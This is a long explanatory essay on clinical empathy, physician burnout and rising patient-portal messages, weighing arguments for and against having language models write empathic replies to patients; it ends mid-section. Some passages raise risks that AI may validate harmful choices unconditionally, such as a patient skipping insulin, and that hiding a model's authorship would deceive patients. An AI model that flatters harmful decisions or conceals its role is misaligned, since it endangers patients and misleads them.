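# Clinician Empathy, Burnout, and Whether AI Can Keep Patient Communication Consistent

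## What empathy, burnout and empathy fatigue mean in medicine

Clinical empathy is a clinician's ability to understand a patient's situation and feelings, show that understanding, and act on it. Burnout is a work-related state of emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a reduced sense of accomplishment. About two in five physicians in the United States report at least one symptom of it. Because burnout and tiredness may reduce empathy, some people propose that language models, AI systems that learn to predict text, should write or help write what patients read. Others doubt that a machine can give patients what they want from a clinician. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how each side defines empathy and in who measures it.

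For example, a woman might open her hospital's patient portal, the secure website where patients see results and write to their clinicians, and find that her mammogram report reads "incomplete, additional imaging needed". She writes to ask whether she has cancer. One physician answers that "incomplete" means more images are needed, that she should book a diagnostic mammogram, and that most of these results are benign. Another tells her that this wording frightens many people, that the radiologist cannot yet judge either way, that most women who go back for more images turn out not to have cancer, and that the imaging desk will call her on Monday morning. Both replies are correct and lead to the same scan, but the second would probably leave her less anxious over the weekend.

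### Feeling, understanding, concern and expression

In 1935 the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik complained that empathy "has come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing", a line quoted in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis and coauthors want researchers to split the concept into parts. Vicarious affect is feeling with someone, as when the physician reads the message and catches some of the woman's dread. Perspective taking is understanding her, for instance realizing that "additional imaging", a routine phrase to a radiologist, can look like a diagnosis to anyone else. Compassion is concern, the wish that she suffer less. All three happen inside the physician, while expressed empathy is what appears in the written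 reply, and it may not match them.

In everyday usage, empathy mixes feeling with understanding. Health care has leaned towards understanding since the 1950s and 1960s, according to Howcroft and colleagues. Hojat, DeSantis and colleagues (2018), in *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, define empathy in patient care as mainly cognitive: an understanding of the patient's suffering, the capacity to communicate that understanding, and an intention to help. Mercer and Reynolds, whose definition appears in *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, add that the clinician checks with the patient that the understanding is accurate, and then acts on it.

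Some definitions of empathy include feeling. *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* (Bennett-Weston and Howick, 2025) cites a review of 39 definitions with six components in common: exploring the patient's perspective, understanding it, reaching a shared understanding, feeling something in response, taking therapeutic action, and maintaining boundaries. The clinician's emotional response, such as concern, need not match the patient's emotion.

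"Sympathy" is also defined inconsistently. *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* (Thirioux, Birault and Jaafari, 2016) defines sympathy as feeling *with* a patient, and empathy as feeling *into* the patient's position while staying aware that the experience belongs to someone else. Patients in a study cited by Howcroft and colleagues used "sympathy" to mean a distant sort of pity.

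Bennett-Weston and Howick also interviewed eight patients and eight practitioners. Both groups thought practitioners had to show empathy, not just experience it inwardly. "It's about acting like they care," said one patient. They also expected practitioners to be moved, within limits, which suggests that they did not see showing empathy as a substitute for feeling it. The interviews give little idea of how common these views are, because the sample was small and came from one English university, where the patients already belonged to an advisory group.

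In a written reply, the writer can name the patient's fear, restate her question and invite her to correct a wrong guess, which covers most of what understanding involves. The writer can also express concern and say what will be done, though a promise to call on Monday helps only if someone makes the call. A written reply cannot include the nodding, eye contact and touch that the interviewees described. It is also poor evidence of what the writer felt, since the warmer of the two mammogram replies could come from a physician who was moved, a physician with a good template, or a machine.

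### Burnout and its neighbours

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists burnout in its International Classification of Diseases but does not class it as a medical condition. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes it to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and gives it three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. In work on clinicians, the second dimension is usually called depersonalisation, which Thirioux and colleagues describe as negative, distant or impersonal attitudes towards other people. It is the part of burnout one would most expect to lead to a curt message.

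Burnout differs from ordinary tiredness, which can come from a new baby as easily as from a full ward and which sleep mostly repairs. Burnout builds up over a long period, and WHO restricts the term to work. A doctor can also have one component of burnout without another. Thirioux and colleagues report that 12% of French trainees in general practice had high scores for exhaustion and 34% for depersonalisation, so some had evidently become detached from patients without being worn out. Not all researchers accept the three-part definition, however. *When work interferes with life* describes a panel of 50 researchers and health professionals that defined burnout as exhaustion alone, provided that it comes from prolonged exposure to problems at work. That definition leaves out detachment from patients and makes burnout harder to distinguish from long-lasting tiredness.

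Compassion fatigue is an older and less precisely defined term. According to *The development of the Compassion Satisfaction and Compassion Fatigue scale*, Joinson was the first to use it, for nurses who take on their patients' stress, and Charles Figley popularised it. Figley argued that people who empathise with suffering come to suffer themselves and then become less able to empathise. Stamm later divided compassion fatigue into burnout and secondary traumatic stress, which is the fear, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts that can follow exposure to other people's trauma. *Compassion Fatigue Among Practicing and Future Psychiatrists* instead treats all three as related but distinct, while conceding that the definitions are vague.

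Empathy fatigue is narrower than burnout. It is a fall in the ability or willingness to empathise after repeated demands for empathy. It can occur without trauma, and a physician who still likes the job might show it by the fortieth message of an evening. Burnout can also occur without empathy fatigue, since a heavy workload and lack of recognition also raise burnout scores. Researchers still disagree about how burnout and empathy affect each other.

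### Does compassion tire people, or does distress?

Figley's model implies that empathy draws down a reserve. *Kindergarten teachers' compassion fatigue* describes each empathic response as using up some emotional and cognitive energy, so the people most inclined to care are the most exposed to compassion fatigue.

The psychologists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer instead attribute the draining state to empathic distress, in which another person's suffering becomes one's own. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* describes the model. Seeing someone suffer normally makes the observer feel a similar unpleasant emotion. If that emotion grows too strong, the distinction between self and other blurs, and the observer withdraws or lashes out. Over a long time, burnout may follow. Compassion, by contrast, goes with positive feeling and a motive to help,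 and the model links it to resilience.

Klimecki and colleagues tested part of this in a training experiment summarised in *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*. Twenty-five women took a six-hour course in empathy, practised at home, and then took a similar course in compassion. Another 28 trained their memory instead. After the empathy course, the first group felt more empathy and more negative feelings when they watched videos. After the compassion course, their positive feelings rose and the increase in negative feelings became smaller. The two stages were also associated with activity in different brain regions.

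The pattern fits Klimecki and Singer's account, but it is weak evidence for a claim about medicine. The participants were healthy volunteers, mostly in their twenties, and two short courses are very different from ten years of work on a cancer ward. The researchers did not assign participants to groups at random. The compassion course always came second, so familiarity with the task could explain some of the change. Participants who practised more did not show larger changes.

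The distinction still matters a great deal in practice. If caring itself exhausts clinicians, a hospital has reason to limit the demands on its staff or shift some of them elsewhere, but if distress is the cause, training might let clinicians keep caring as much as before.

### Who does the rating

Most research on these subjects relies on questionnaires, and who fills them in matters as much as the questions. The details below about the Maslach inventory, the most widely used measure of burnout, come from *Perceived Emotional Support and Burnout Dimensions Among Physical Therapists*. Those about the Jefferson scale come from Hojat and colleagues.

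| Instrument | Who answers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) | Clinicians, about themselves | 22 items on frequency, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day): 9 on exhaustion, 5 on depersonalisation, 8 on accomplishment |
| Jefferson Scale of Empathy (JSE) | Clinicians or students, about their own attitudes | 20 items from 1 to 7, total 20 to 140 |
| CARE measure | Patients, about a clinician they have consulted | 10 items, total 10 to 50 |
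| Single-item scale | Often proxy raters, who judge a reply without being the patient | One question, such as how empathic the reply is |

The JSE measures what clinicians think about empathy and about themselves. Hojat and colleagues admit that most of its items are transparent, so respondents can choose the answer that looks best. They added a separate scale to detect people trying to make a good impression. Bennett-Weston and Howick cite critics who object that the JSE omits emotion or therapeutic action. They also note that practitioners' ratings of their own empathy differ from patients' ratings of it. A drop in JSE scores is therefore weaker evidence about what patients experience than a drop in CARE scores would be.

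Single-item scales have a different weakness. When they ask about empathy without defining it, each rater has to supply a definition. Proxy raters are also not in the position of a patient who is, for example, waiting for a scan. Howcroft and colleagues plan a review that will exclude any study that treats empathy as a simple judgement without defining it or specifying the behaviour involved. Some of the best-known comparisons of AI with clinicians used ratings of this kind.

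Studies in this field often report the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The SMD lets researchers compare results from different scales. In a study by Hojat and colleagues, 6,009 first-year students of osteopathic medicine averaged 116.5 on the JSE, with a standard deviation of 10.85. A class that averaged 111.1 would be half a standard deviation lower, an SMD of 0.5.

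A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If exhaustion and empathy correlated at −0.3, exhaustion would account for 9% of the variation in empathy (0.3 squared), but the correlation alone would not show whether either one caused the other.

### How much burnout, and how many messages

The most recent large figures on US physicians come from the American Medical Association (AMA). Its *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain* shows that the share reporting at least one symptom of burnout fell from 48.2% in 2023 to 43.2% in 2024 and 41.9% in 2025. Rates ranged from 23.3% in infectious diseases to 49.8% in emergency medicine. The nearly 19,000 respondents all came from the 106 participating health systems, so they are not a random sample of the profession. A separate,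 peer-reviewed series, reported in the AMA's *National physician burnout survey*, found rates of 45.5% in 2011, 62.8% in 2021 and 45.2% in 2023. Burnout has therefore fallen from its pandemic peak to roughly its 2011 level.

"At least one symptom" is a loose criterion for burnout. In studies that use the MBI, it commonly means scoring at least 27 out of 54 for exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 for depersonalisation, the thresholds in *Spirituality and Religiosity of Internal Medicine Physicians in the USA*. A person can reach 10 points on the five depersonalisation items by averaging 2, which stands for "once a month or less". *Prevalence and correlates of depression, anxiety, and burnout among physicians* found that other researchers count only people with poor scores on all three parts of the MBI. The choice of criterion can make a large difference. Among the French trainees, 58% reported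 burnout symptoms and 7% had extreme scores on every part.

Meanwhile, patients have been sending more written messages. A June 2026 *JAMA* study by Jane Long and colleagues covers more than 2,000 US hospitals and 47,000 clinics that use the Epic records system. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that in this study, messages from patients rose from 0.99 to 2.50 a year per active patient between 2020 and 2025, an increase of 153%. Among patients who sent any, the rate rose from 2.2 to 5.4. Office visits rose by 17% over the same years and telephone calls fell by only 6%, so the messages added to the existing work. Patients sent 1.34 billion messages in all, according to NYU Langone Health, where the team works.

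Earlier research cited by AJMC found that more than 30% of patient messages are administrative, so many don't call for empathy. The volume may still strain the people who answer them. The AMA's *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* mentions a study in which physicians in the top quarter for message volume had more than six times the odds of burnout of those in the bottom quarter. That comparison doesn't show that messages cause burnout, since physicians who get more messages may also have more work of other kinds.

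### How a language model works

To produce text, a language model calculates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. The software picks one and repeats the process. The calculation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of human writing. That writing includes many people consoling and advising one another. Mark Thornton, a psychologist whom the Association for Psychological Science interviewed, regards the apparent empathy of these systems as a synthesis of those people's empathy.

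Developers normally leave a language model's weights fixed after training. Conversations do not change them, so the model processes the last message of a long day with the same weights as the first. The same question can still get differently worded answers, because most products pick each word partly at random.

The model can draw on its weights and the text in its context window for each reply. The window has limited length and holds the conversation so far, along with anything else the software adds, perhaps the mammogram report and a list of medicines. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the hospital or the software company. These might tell the model to write in plain language, acknowledge worry before explaining a result, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. Editing a few lines of that prompt can change the tone of every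 later reply.

By default, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If the woman with the mammogram writes again in the spring, the model has no record of her earlier fear unless the product has stored it and adds it to the context window. Many products now do this with saved notes or past conversations, so how well an AI system "remembers" a patient depends largely on the software around the model.

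Companies also replace their models, often within months. The new version has different weights, so it may respond differently to the same system prompt. A clinic that checked the tone of its replies in March may be using a new model by October that nobody there has checked.

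## The argument that AI can stay empathic where clinicians tire

In February 2024, three psychologists and a philosopher published *In praise of empathic AI*, a short essay in favour of AI that writes empathically. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues had disagreed in the past about what empathy is and how much good it does, and one of them, Paul Bloom, had written a book called *Against Empathy*. But they agreed that people benefit from feeling understood and cared about. They set aside whether a machine can have empathy and asked how its expressions of empathy make the recipient feel.

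Tiredness is one of four contrasts they draw between people and ChatGPT. People grow tired of empathising and become reluctant to do it, while ChatGPT "does not show a decline". People also tend to avoid empathising with strangers, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules of fairness for someone they feel for. ChatGPT did not seem to do any of these.

The argument is strongest when AI is compared with the care people actually get. The psychologist Molly Crockett called contests between AI and humans "rigged" because they leave out faces, voices and relationships. In *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron replied that she was comparing AI with an ideal. Real friends and therapists are sometimes tired or distracted and only go through the motions of caring, they argued, and many people already seek support in writing from strangers. On this view, a patient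 who writes to the portal at ten at night should compare the model's reply with what the clinic would otherwise send, which may be two hurried lines on Thursday. Desmond Ong, a psychologist interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, makes a similar point about a chatbot at 2 a.m.: "it's never tired, it's always patient".

### What the claim rests on

Inzlicht and colleagues based their four contrasts on their own conversations with ChatGPT, using prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments. Their essay gives no number of trials, no independent ratings and no scores that could have shown a decline. They are suitably cautious, writing that the testing "suggests" that ChatGPT lacks some human failings.

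Later papers dropped much of that caution. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) write that AI gives support "without showing a decline in empathy quality", and cite the essay for it. In their own four experiments, 556 people judged single replies to short descriptions of someone's experience, so the experiments could not have detected a decline, and they call for studies of longer interactions. Ovsyannikova nevertheless said "AI doesn't get tired" in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*.

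Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, goes further and describes the essay's prompting as "demonstrating" that AI overcomes fatigue. Muthukumar concludes that AI can write thorough replies without the cognitive or compassion fatigue natural to humans, and suggests that physicians use it to draft answers to patients. The paper also reports an experiment that deserves scrutiny because readers could easily take it as support for that conclusion.

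On 29 January 2024, Muthukumar gave nine scenarios to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude and recorded their replies. British health workers recruited through the research platform Prolific responded to the same nine. Only four scenarios involved speaking to a patient: news of a serious illness, a long wait in an emergency department, a lost blood sample, and grave news about an alcohol-related illness. The others included an overworked colleague and a trip cancelled because of a relative's illness. Thirty people then rated three replies to each scenario, one from each source and labelled only A, B and C, on a scale from 1 (not at all compassionate) to 5 (very compassionate).

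ChatGPT and Claude each averaged 4.1 and the health workers 2.6. The gap was widest for the lost blood sample. The health worker wrote that the sample had clotted and the team needed another, adding "Sorry about that." This reply scored 1.9, against 4.0 for each chatbot. The highest-rated reply in the study, at 4.4, was Claude's to the patient stuck in the emergency department. Claude apologised, explained the delay, offered a blanket, water and snacks, and promised regular updates, but staff would have to provide the items and updates.

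Length explains much of this gap. Muthukumar found that longer replies scored higher and length accounted for about 48% of the variation in average scores. It is hard to tell how much of the gap would remain if the replies were equally long, because some of the paper's figures conflict. For the cancelled trip, it lists a gap of 1.6 points and a difference of only 37 characters, which would suggest that length is not the only factor, but the health worker's and Claude's replies printed for that scenario run to roughly 200 and 430 characters. For the first scenario, it lists a gap of zero, although it scores the chatbots 4.2 and 3.4 and the human 2.5.

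Muthukumar collected the chatbots' replies on one day and did not test whether they changed with repetition. The study also did not record whether the health workers were tired or burned out. They wrote all nine replies in 8 to 15 minutes, for modest pay, and may have kept them short because they were rushing or thought a brief answer was enough. The experiment is therefore evidence of how raters judge one batch of text, and Muthukumar's remark about fatigue is an assumption it did not test.

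In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave language models psychological tests designed for people. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on a test of understanding emotions, compared with an average of 0.71 for psychology students. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, it scored 14, compared with about 45 for students. Williams and Rosman infer that models can give steady support without emotional fatigue because they understand feelings without sharing them. That would fit Klimecki and Singer's account, in which people withdraw because of distress. But a model's answers to a questionnaire about its feelings are poor evidence of what happens inside it. Williams and Rosman also ran each test in a separate session, so they did not observe models under a long run of emotional demands.

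### The argument in five premises

Applied to medicine, the argument needs five premises. Each could turn out to be false, and different evidence would count against each.

1. *Clinicians' expressed empathy falls under load.* The premise would fail if exhausted clinicians treated patients as warmly as rested ones do. It would be in trouble if the fall appeared only in clinicians' ratings of themselves, such as the JSE, and not in patients' ratings or in recordings of consultations.
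2. *Expressed empathy benefits patients.* Trials in which a warmer manner made no difference to trust, anxiety or health would defeat this. A correlation between the two gives it only weak support, because patients who are recovering well may also rate their doctors more kindly.
3. *A model's expressed empathy does not fall.* Evidence against this would be a tone that deteriorates in the course of a long conversation, or that changes when patients phrase the same worry differently or the company releases a new version.
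4. *Patients get the benefit when the words come from a model.* This would fail if the benefit depends on believing that a person wrote them. There are already signs of trouble. Inzlicht and Anat Perry, a psychologist sceptical of AI empathy, are two of the four researchers behind the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, which concludes that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than humans' but mark text down when they think that AI produced it.
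5. *Nothing of equal worth is lost.* Evidence that warmer models are less accurate or less candid would count against this, as would evidence that clinicians miss symptoms when they no longer compose their own replies, or that patients lose a relationship they valued.

If all five premises hold, a hospital that has a model write some of its messages gives patients more of the empathic communication that helps them. How fully each premise must hold depends on how the hospital uses the model. A chatbot that answers patients directly requires all five to hold fully. When a physician edits and sends a draft reply, as Muthukumar proposes, the patient still hears from a person who has taken responsibility for the words. But fatigue remains a problem, because an exhausted physician has to check the draft.

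Someone who rejects the premise that clinicians tire could still argue for AI because clinicians lack time. Inzlicht and Cameron do not separate the two arguments when they suggest that physicians may have been overworked in a well-known 2023 comparison, in which raters found their replies less empathic than ChatGPT's. The difference affects what a hospital should do. If physicians write curtly because they have ninety seconds per message, more staff or fewer administrative messages might help as much as a model would.

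Whether patients benefit may be the hardest premise to settle. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to experiences from their own lives. Participants chose the human 58% of the time on average, but the AI's responses made them feel more heard. Supporters of the argument can cite the ratings, while opponents can cite the choices. The study did not test patients awaiting news from their own clinic, such as a scan result.

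### Tireless, consistent and good

The core of the claim is sound because of how language models work, and it does not depend on tests of ChatGPT for fatigue. A physician answering the fortieth message of the evening is affected by the previous thirty-nine, but a model is not, provided that each conversation starts afresh. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* by opening a fresh session for each of the 100 patients' questions they put to ChatGPT and Gemini, and by switching the memory feature off. A clinic that does the same would be using the same system for its thousandth patient of the day as for its first.

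A model does not tire, in the sense that its replies do not get worse because of the work it has already done. This is a real but narrow advantage. Consistency also requires that patients in similar situations get similar replies, and a model can fail at this because its wording is partly random or because a patient phrased the question differently. A long conversation is the closest equivalent to a long shift, since by the sixtieth message the model is also working from the previous fifty-nine, and fixed weights do not guarantee that its tone will stay the same.

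Two AI systems that don't tire can also differ greatly from each other. Burns and colleagues gave Gemini and ChatGPT the same 100 questions and found that Gemini averaged 889 words per reply and ChatGPT 477. Disclaimers that the system was not a doctor, or similar statements, appeared in 58% of Gemini's replies and 10% of ChatGPT's. A hospital that switched from one to the other would change what its patients read far more than fatigue changes a physician's communication over a day.

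Consistency does not make a reply good. As the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) indicates, people can like replies that follow a template. Inzlicht and Cameron concede that AI's advantage may shrink as people get bored with its predictable answers. AI replies can also be consistently too hard to read. In the study by Burns and colleagues, physicians wrote at about a ninth-grade reading level and Gemini at about an eleventh-grade one, while the American Medical Association recommends sixth grade or below for patient materials.

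Suppose, for illustration, that patients would rate a physician's replies 4.5 out of 5 in the morning and 3.5 by evening, and a model's replies 3.5 all day. The model would be more consistent, but most patients would be worse off with it. A badly worded system prompt also affects every patient until somebody notices, whereas a physician's bad evening affects only the patients who write that evening.

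### The warnings of its own supporters

Inzlicht and colleagues spend much of their essay on what could go wrong. A person can empathise and still disapprove, but they warn that AI may validate people unconditionally, expressing empathy even for self-indulgent or harmful behaviour and so encouraging it. An ordinary example in medicine is a patient with diabetes who writes that she is going to skip her insulin because it makes her gain weight. She needs someone to take the worry seriously and also to tell her clearly that stopping is dangerous. Inzlicht and colleagues left open whether AI has the moral discernment to do this.

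They also worry that people who get used to tireless empathy may come to see the limited, conditional empathy of humans as cold, and end up lonelier. For example, a patient used to four warm paragraphs from the portal might read a surgeon's two accurate sentences as indifference. The essay has no data on this, and studies of single replies can't provide any.

Another risk, according to Inzlicht and colleagues, is that people who leave expressing concern to AI may become less able or less willing to do it themselves, much as satellite navigation may weaken people's ability to find their way around their own towns. In four preregistered studies reported in *Go Cry to Gpt*, Shastry and Gray (2026) found that people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to hand empathic work over to ChatGPT. The studies also found less empathic questioning and less time spent comforting others. These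 results show people making less effort when an alternative is available, but not losing the skill, and the conference abstract does not mention clinicians.

The essay itself allows that AI might help people express empathy if they use it to offset their own biases and limits, and *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) argues for this kind of training. In a hospital, AI's effect may depend largely on whether clinicians write first and have the model comment, or just send a draft the model has written.

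Inzlicht and colleagues call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy empathic AI without telling people what it is. If patients value a reply less once they know a model wrote it, a hospital could preserve the benefit by not telling them, but these supporters of the argument reject that option. Inzlicht also told the University of Toronto that AI should supplement human empathy and "never replace the human touch entirely".

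## The arguments against relying on AI for empathy

Critics of AI empathy have different complaints. The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair, the psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern and the psychologist Anat Perry hold that a model's words, however well written, can't replace a clinician's. Jeremy Howick, who directs a centre for empathic healthcare at the University of Leicester, accepts that AI's replies often come across as warmer than doctors' and blames doctors' working conditions. Kreitmair's argument would lead a hospital to remove warm language from its chatbot, whereas Howick's would lead it to start by reducing its doctors' paperwork.

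### Recognition of one person by another

Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, bases her argument on recognition, an idea she takes from the philosopher Hegel. To recognise someone is to treat them as a person whose reasons count. Her example is Mrs Miller, who has chest pains and fainting spells but wants to put off a heart test because she is flying to California to help her son with a new baby. The cardiologist asks about the family, takes the trip seriously as a reason to wait, and still advises her to have the test first. Kreitmair considers it essential that the cardiologist could have ignored what mattered to Mrs Miller but chose not to.

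Kreitmair contrasts this with Linda, an AI agent that the company Hippocratic AI built to phone people after hospital treatment for heart failure. In a video demonstration with an actor, Linda asks what he is looking forward to at home, how many grandchildren he has and what breed his dog is, before turning to his medicines. Captions label these moments "Builds rapport with patient" and "Expresses empathy". Kreitmair argues that the software can only imitate recognition, because it doesn't matter to Linda whether a patient lives or dies. She also doubts a survey on the company's website in which nurses and physicians rated Linda above human nurses at getting to know patients. Its questions included whether Linda cared about the respondent, but the respondents had apparently only watched the video.

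Kreitmair argues that recognition has at least three conditions and that a chatbot meets none of them. Recognition must be voluntary, and a model does not choose to be polite. It requires a capacity for consciousness, because seeing a situation from someone else's position takes imagination. It must also be mutual, and a chatbot cannot be wronged the way a nurse is wronged by a patient who screams insults. In Kreitmair's view, clinicians do not have to share their patients' feelings to recognise them, just as a professor can recognise a heartbroken student by allowing more time for an essay without feeling heartbroken. The condition about consciousness is the easiest to dispute, since scientists have no agreed test for consciousness and Kreitmair dismisses the opposing view in a footnote.

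Some patients prefer chatbots, partly because they worry less about being judged. Kreitmair answers that a counsellor's acceptance means something only because the counsellor could have disapproved. She is less convincing on the objection that a chatbot is better than a rushed conversation or none. She writes that staff shortages do not oblige hospitals to provide inadequate care, but she leaves the remedy to others. That is little help to the woman with the mammogram if she must choose between a model's reply tonight and two hurried lines from a clinician on Thursday.

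Kreitmair would allow chatbots that answer factual questions, provided that they have no human name, face or show of concern and only supplement clinicians. Such a chatbot could tell the woman that "incomplete" means more images are needed, but not that this wording frightens many people. Her argument applies less clearly to draft replies. A physician who reads the woman's message and changes the draft to fit her may well recognise her in Kreitmair's sense, while one who sends an identical text after only a glance does not.

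### Emotional engagement as part of treatment

Kreitmair says that imitation recognition would be insufficient even if it led patients to follow their treatment. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) makes a claim that depends more on results. It describes clinical empathy as using one's own emotional responses to imagine what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient, which requires more than general knowledge of how people react to bad news.

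Critics of relying on AI for empathy give three reasons why a doctor's empathy makes treatment work better. First, patients hint at a problem before they disclose it, for instance by saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to notice their worry. Second, patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, but they are more likely to trust the doctor and follow the advice if they think the doctor is genuinely worried about them. Third, cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised when giving the diagnosis coped better and sought treatment and support more actively.

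All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives. Montemayor and colleagues even accept that the clinician need not be in any special subjective state, though Kreitmair would not. If the patient's sense of being cared for produces the benefits, AI-written text that creates that sense might produce them too.

Their answer is that empathic AI is "either impossible or unethical". They argue that it is impossible because a machine has no intention to help, so any help it gives is accidental. The claim that the help is accidental is weak, because a hospital that has checked a model's replies to thousands of messages has good reason to expect the next one to be helpful, just as it relies on thermometers, which have no intentions. The paper also predates ChatGPT, and its description of AI as applying rules to cases does not fit language models well.

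The ethical half of the argument is stronger. If patients believe a person is attending to them, the hospital has deceived them. If they know it is a machine, Montemayor and colleagues do not expect the same clinical benefits, although they say researchers need to test this. They would accept an AI that works like a "smart journal" and helps people reflect on their feelings, as long as nobody calls it empathy. With health systems short of money, they fear that the label would gradually lower what patients expect from staff.

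How much engagement matters may vary with the kind of care. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant, which must help the patient, from mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health. A question about whether to fast before a blood test probably belongs in the first category, but the fortieth message from a dialysis patient may not.

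### Empathy that costs the giver something

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that AI's tirelessness counts against its empathy. She observes that people respond well to AI's empathy until they learn where it came from. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, describe her two explanations for this and dispute both. The first is that knowing AI produced the words destroys any sense that someone shares one's pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so people who offer it show that the recipient matters to them, while AI's empathy takes no time or emotion and therefore doesn't show this.

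Perry has since described empathy as a signal of how someone will behave later. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), she reports experiments in which the effort people believed a human had made strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. Her reasoning resembles the theory of honest signals, which holds that signals are more reliable when they are hard to produce or fake. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) applies that theory to writing. Putting a feeling into words takes effort, which is evidence of the feeling, so a stuttered apology may repair a relationship better than an eloquent one.

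If Perry is right, clinicians' empathy is valuable partly because of the same limits that make them tire. A physician who has ninety seconds for a message and spends sixty of them on the woman's fear shows her something about how the clinic will treat her, and she might reasonably take it as a sign that someone will call on Monday. An equally warm sentence from a model gives her no evidence that anyone will call.

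Tagesson and Stenseke reply that empathy can help people whatever they think of it, as a parent's empathy helps a child who doubts it. Attitudes to AI can also change. In one experiment they cite, participants who were told that an AI had a caring motive rated it as more empathic than those who were told otherwise did. This is a fair objection to the word "never" in Perry's title.

Tagesson and Stenseke are less persuasive on whether empathy must draw on a limited supply to be valued. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug someone from another social group. They argue that the people hugged would hardly value the hug less on learning this. But a hug takes time and attention whatever the giver believes about the supply of empathy. They also imagine a personalised AI that treats its own user as more important than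 anyone else. That might suit a companion app, but it would not suit a hospital, where all patients have an equal claim to attention.

Physicians are paid to answer patients and have to answer all of them, so a kind message from a clinic has never been as strong a sign of caring as a kind letter from a friend.

### When kind words are part of the job

All three arguments compare AI with a clinician who is paying attention. One answer is that medical definitions of empathy, as Howcroft and colleagues note, typically require understanding but not shared feeling. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* cites the Society for General Internal Medicine's definition of empathy as correctly acknowledging another person's emotional state "without experiencing that state oneself". A text that correctly names the woman's fear seems to meet this definition.

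The definitions show that AI's lack of shared feeling is not enough to rule it out. But they don't show that wording alone is enough, because they were written with clinicians in mind and assume that someone is there to understand the patient and act. Patients and practitioners in Bennett-Weston and Howick's interviews also expected practitioners to be moved to some extent.

Another answer is that clinicians' kind words can also be routine. Larson and Yao (2005), in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship*, compare physicians with flight attendants and bill collectors, whose jobs require them to manage the emotions they feel and show. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983). Physicians can do it by deep acting, using imagination and memory to bring on a real response to the patient as a method actor would,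 or by surface acting, showing empathy they do not feel. Larson and Yao prefer deep acting but accept surface acting when a physician can't immediately understand the patient. Larson said in the University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) that health professionals should show empathy "even when it's hard to do so".

In the primary care interviews, "enacting" empathy without investing emotionally emerged as a necessary way for clinicians to protect themselves. Students are less comfortable with it. *Being kind in unkind spaces* cites several studies in which they criticised blanket empathetic statements and "fake" practice encounters. The essayist Leslie Jamison had to reward such statements when she worked as an actor in medical students' examinations. According to *Empathy in the Age of AI*, when Jamison was a patient herself, she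 found these shallow expressions of understanding worse than nothing.

A doctor who types "that must be very hard" out of habit gives the patient no more emotional engagement than a chatbot would. But the doctor has still made some effort, which Perry values, and may start to mean the words while writing them. Lantos, a paediatrician and bioethicist, adds that a physician who could be moved but chooses detachment is failing, whereas an AI system cannot be moved.

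Long-term surface acting may also lead to emotional exhaustion and burnout in the person doing it, according to *Relationship Between Emotional Labor and Job Performance in Emergency Nurses*. This gives a hospital some reason to let software draft stock phrases so that staff can save their effort for patients who need more, but not to hand over conversations in which a clinician would have been genuinely engaged.

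### Doctors made to work like machines

Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, responds to a review in which raters found AI's replies more empathic than health professionals' in 13 of 15 studies. He notes that the studies compared only written replies and that none measured harm, such as a missed warning sign. But he still thinks the result reflects doctors' working conditions. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records and have to follow set protocols, which makes them "play the bot game", so he is not surprised that the bot wins. He adds that chronic stress depletes the emotional reserves empathy needs.

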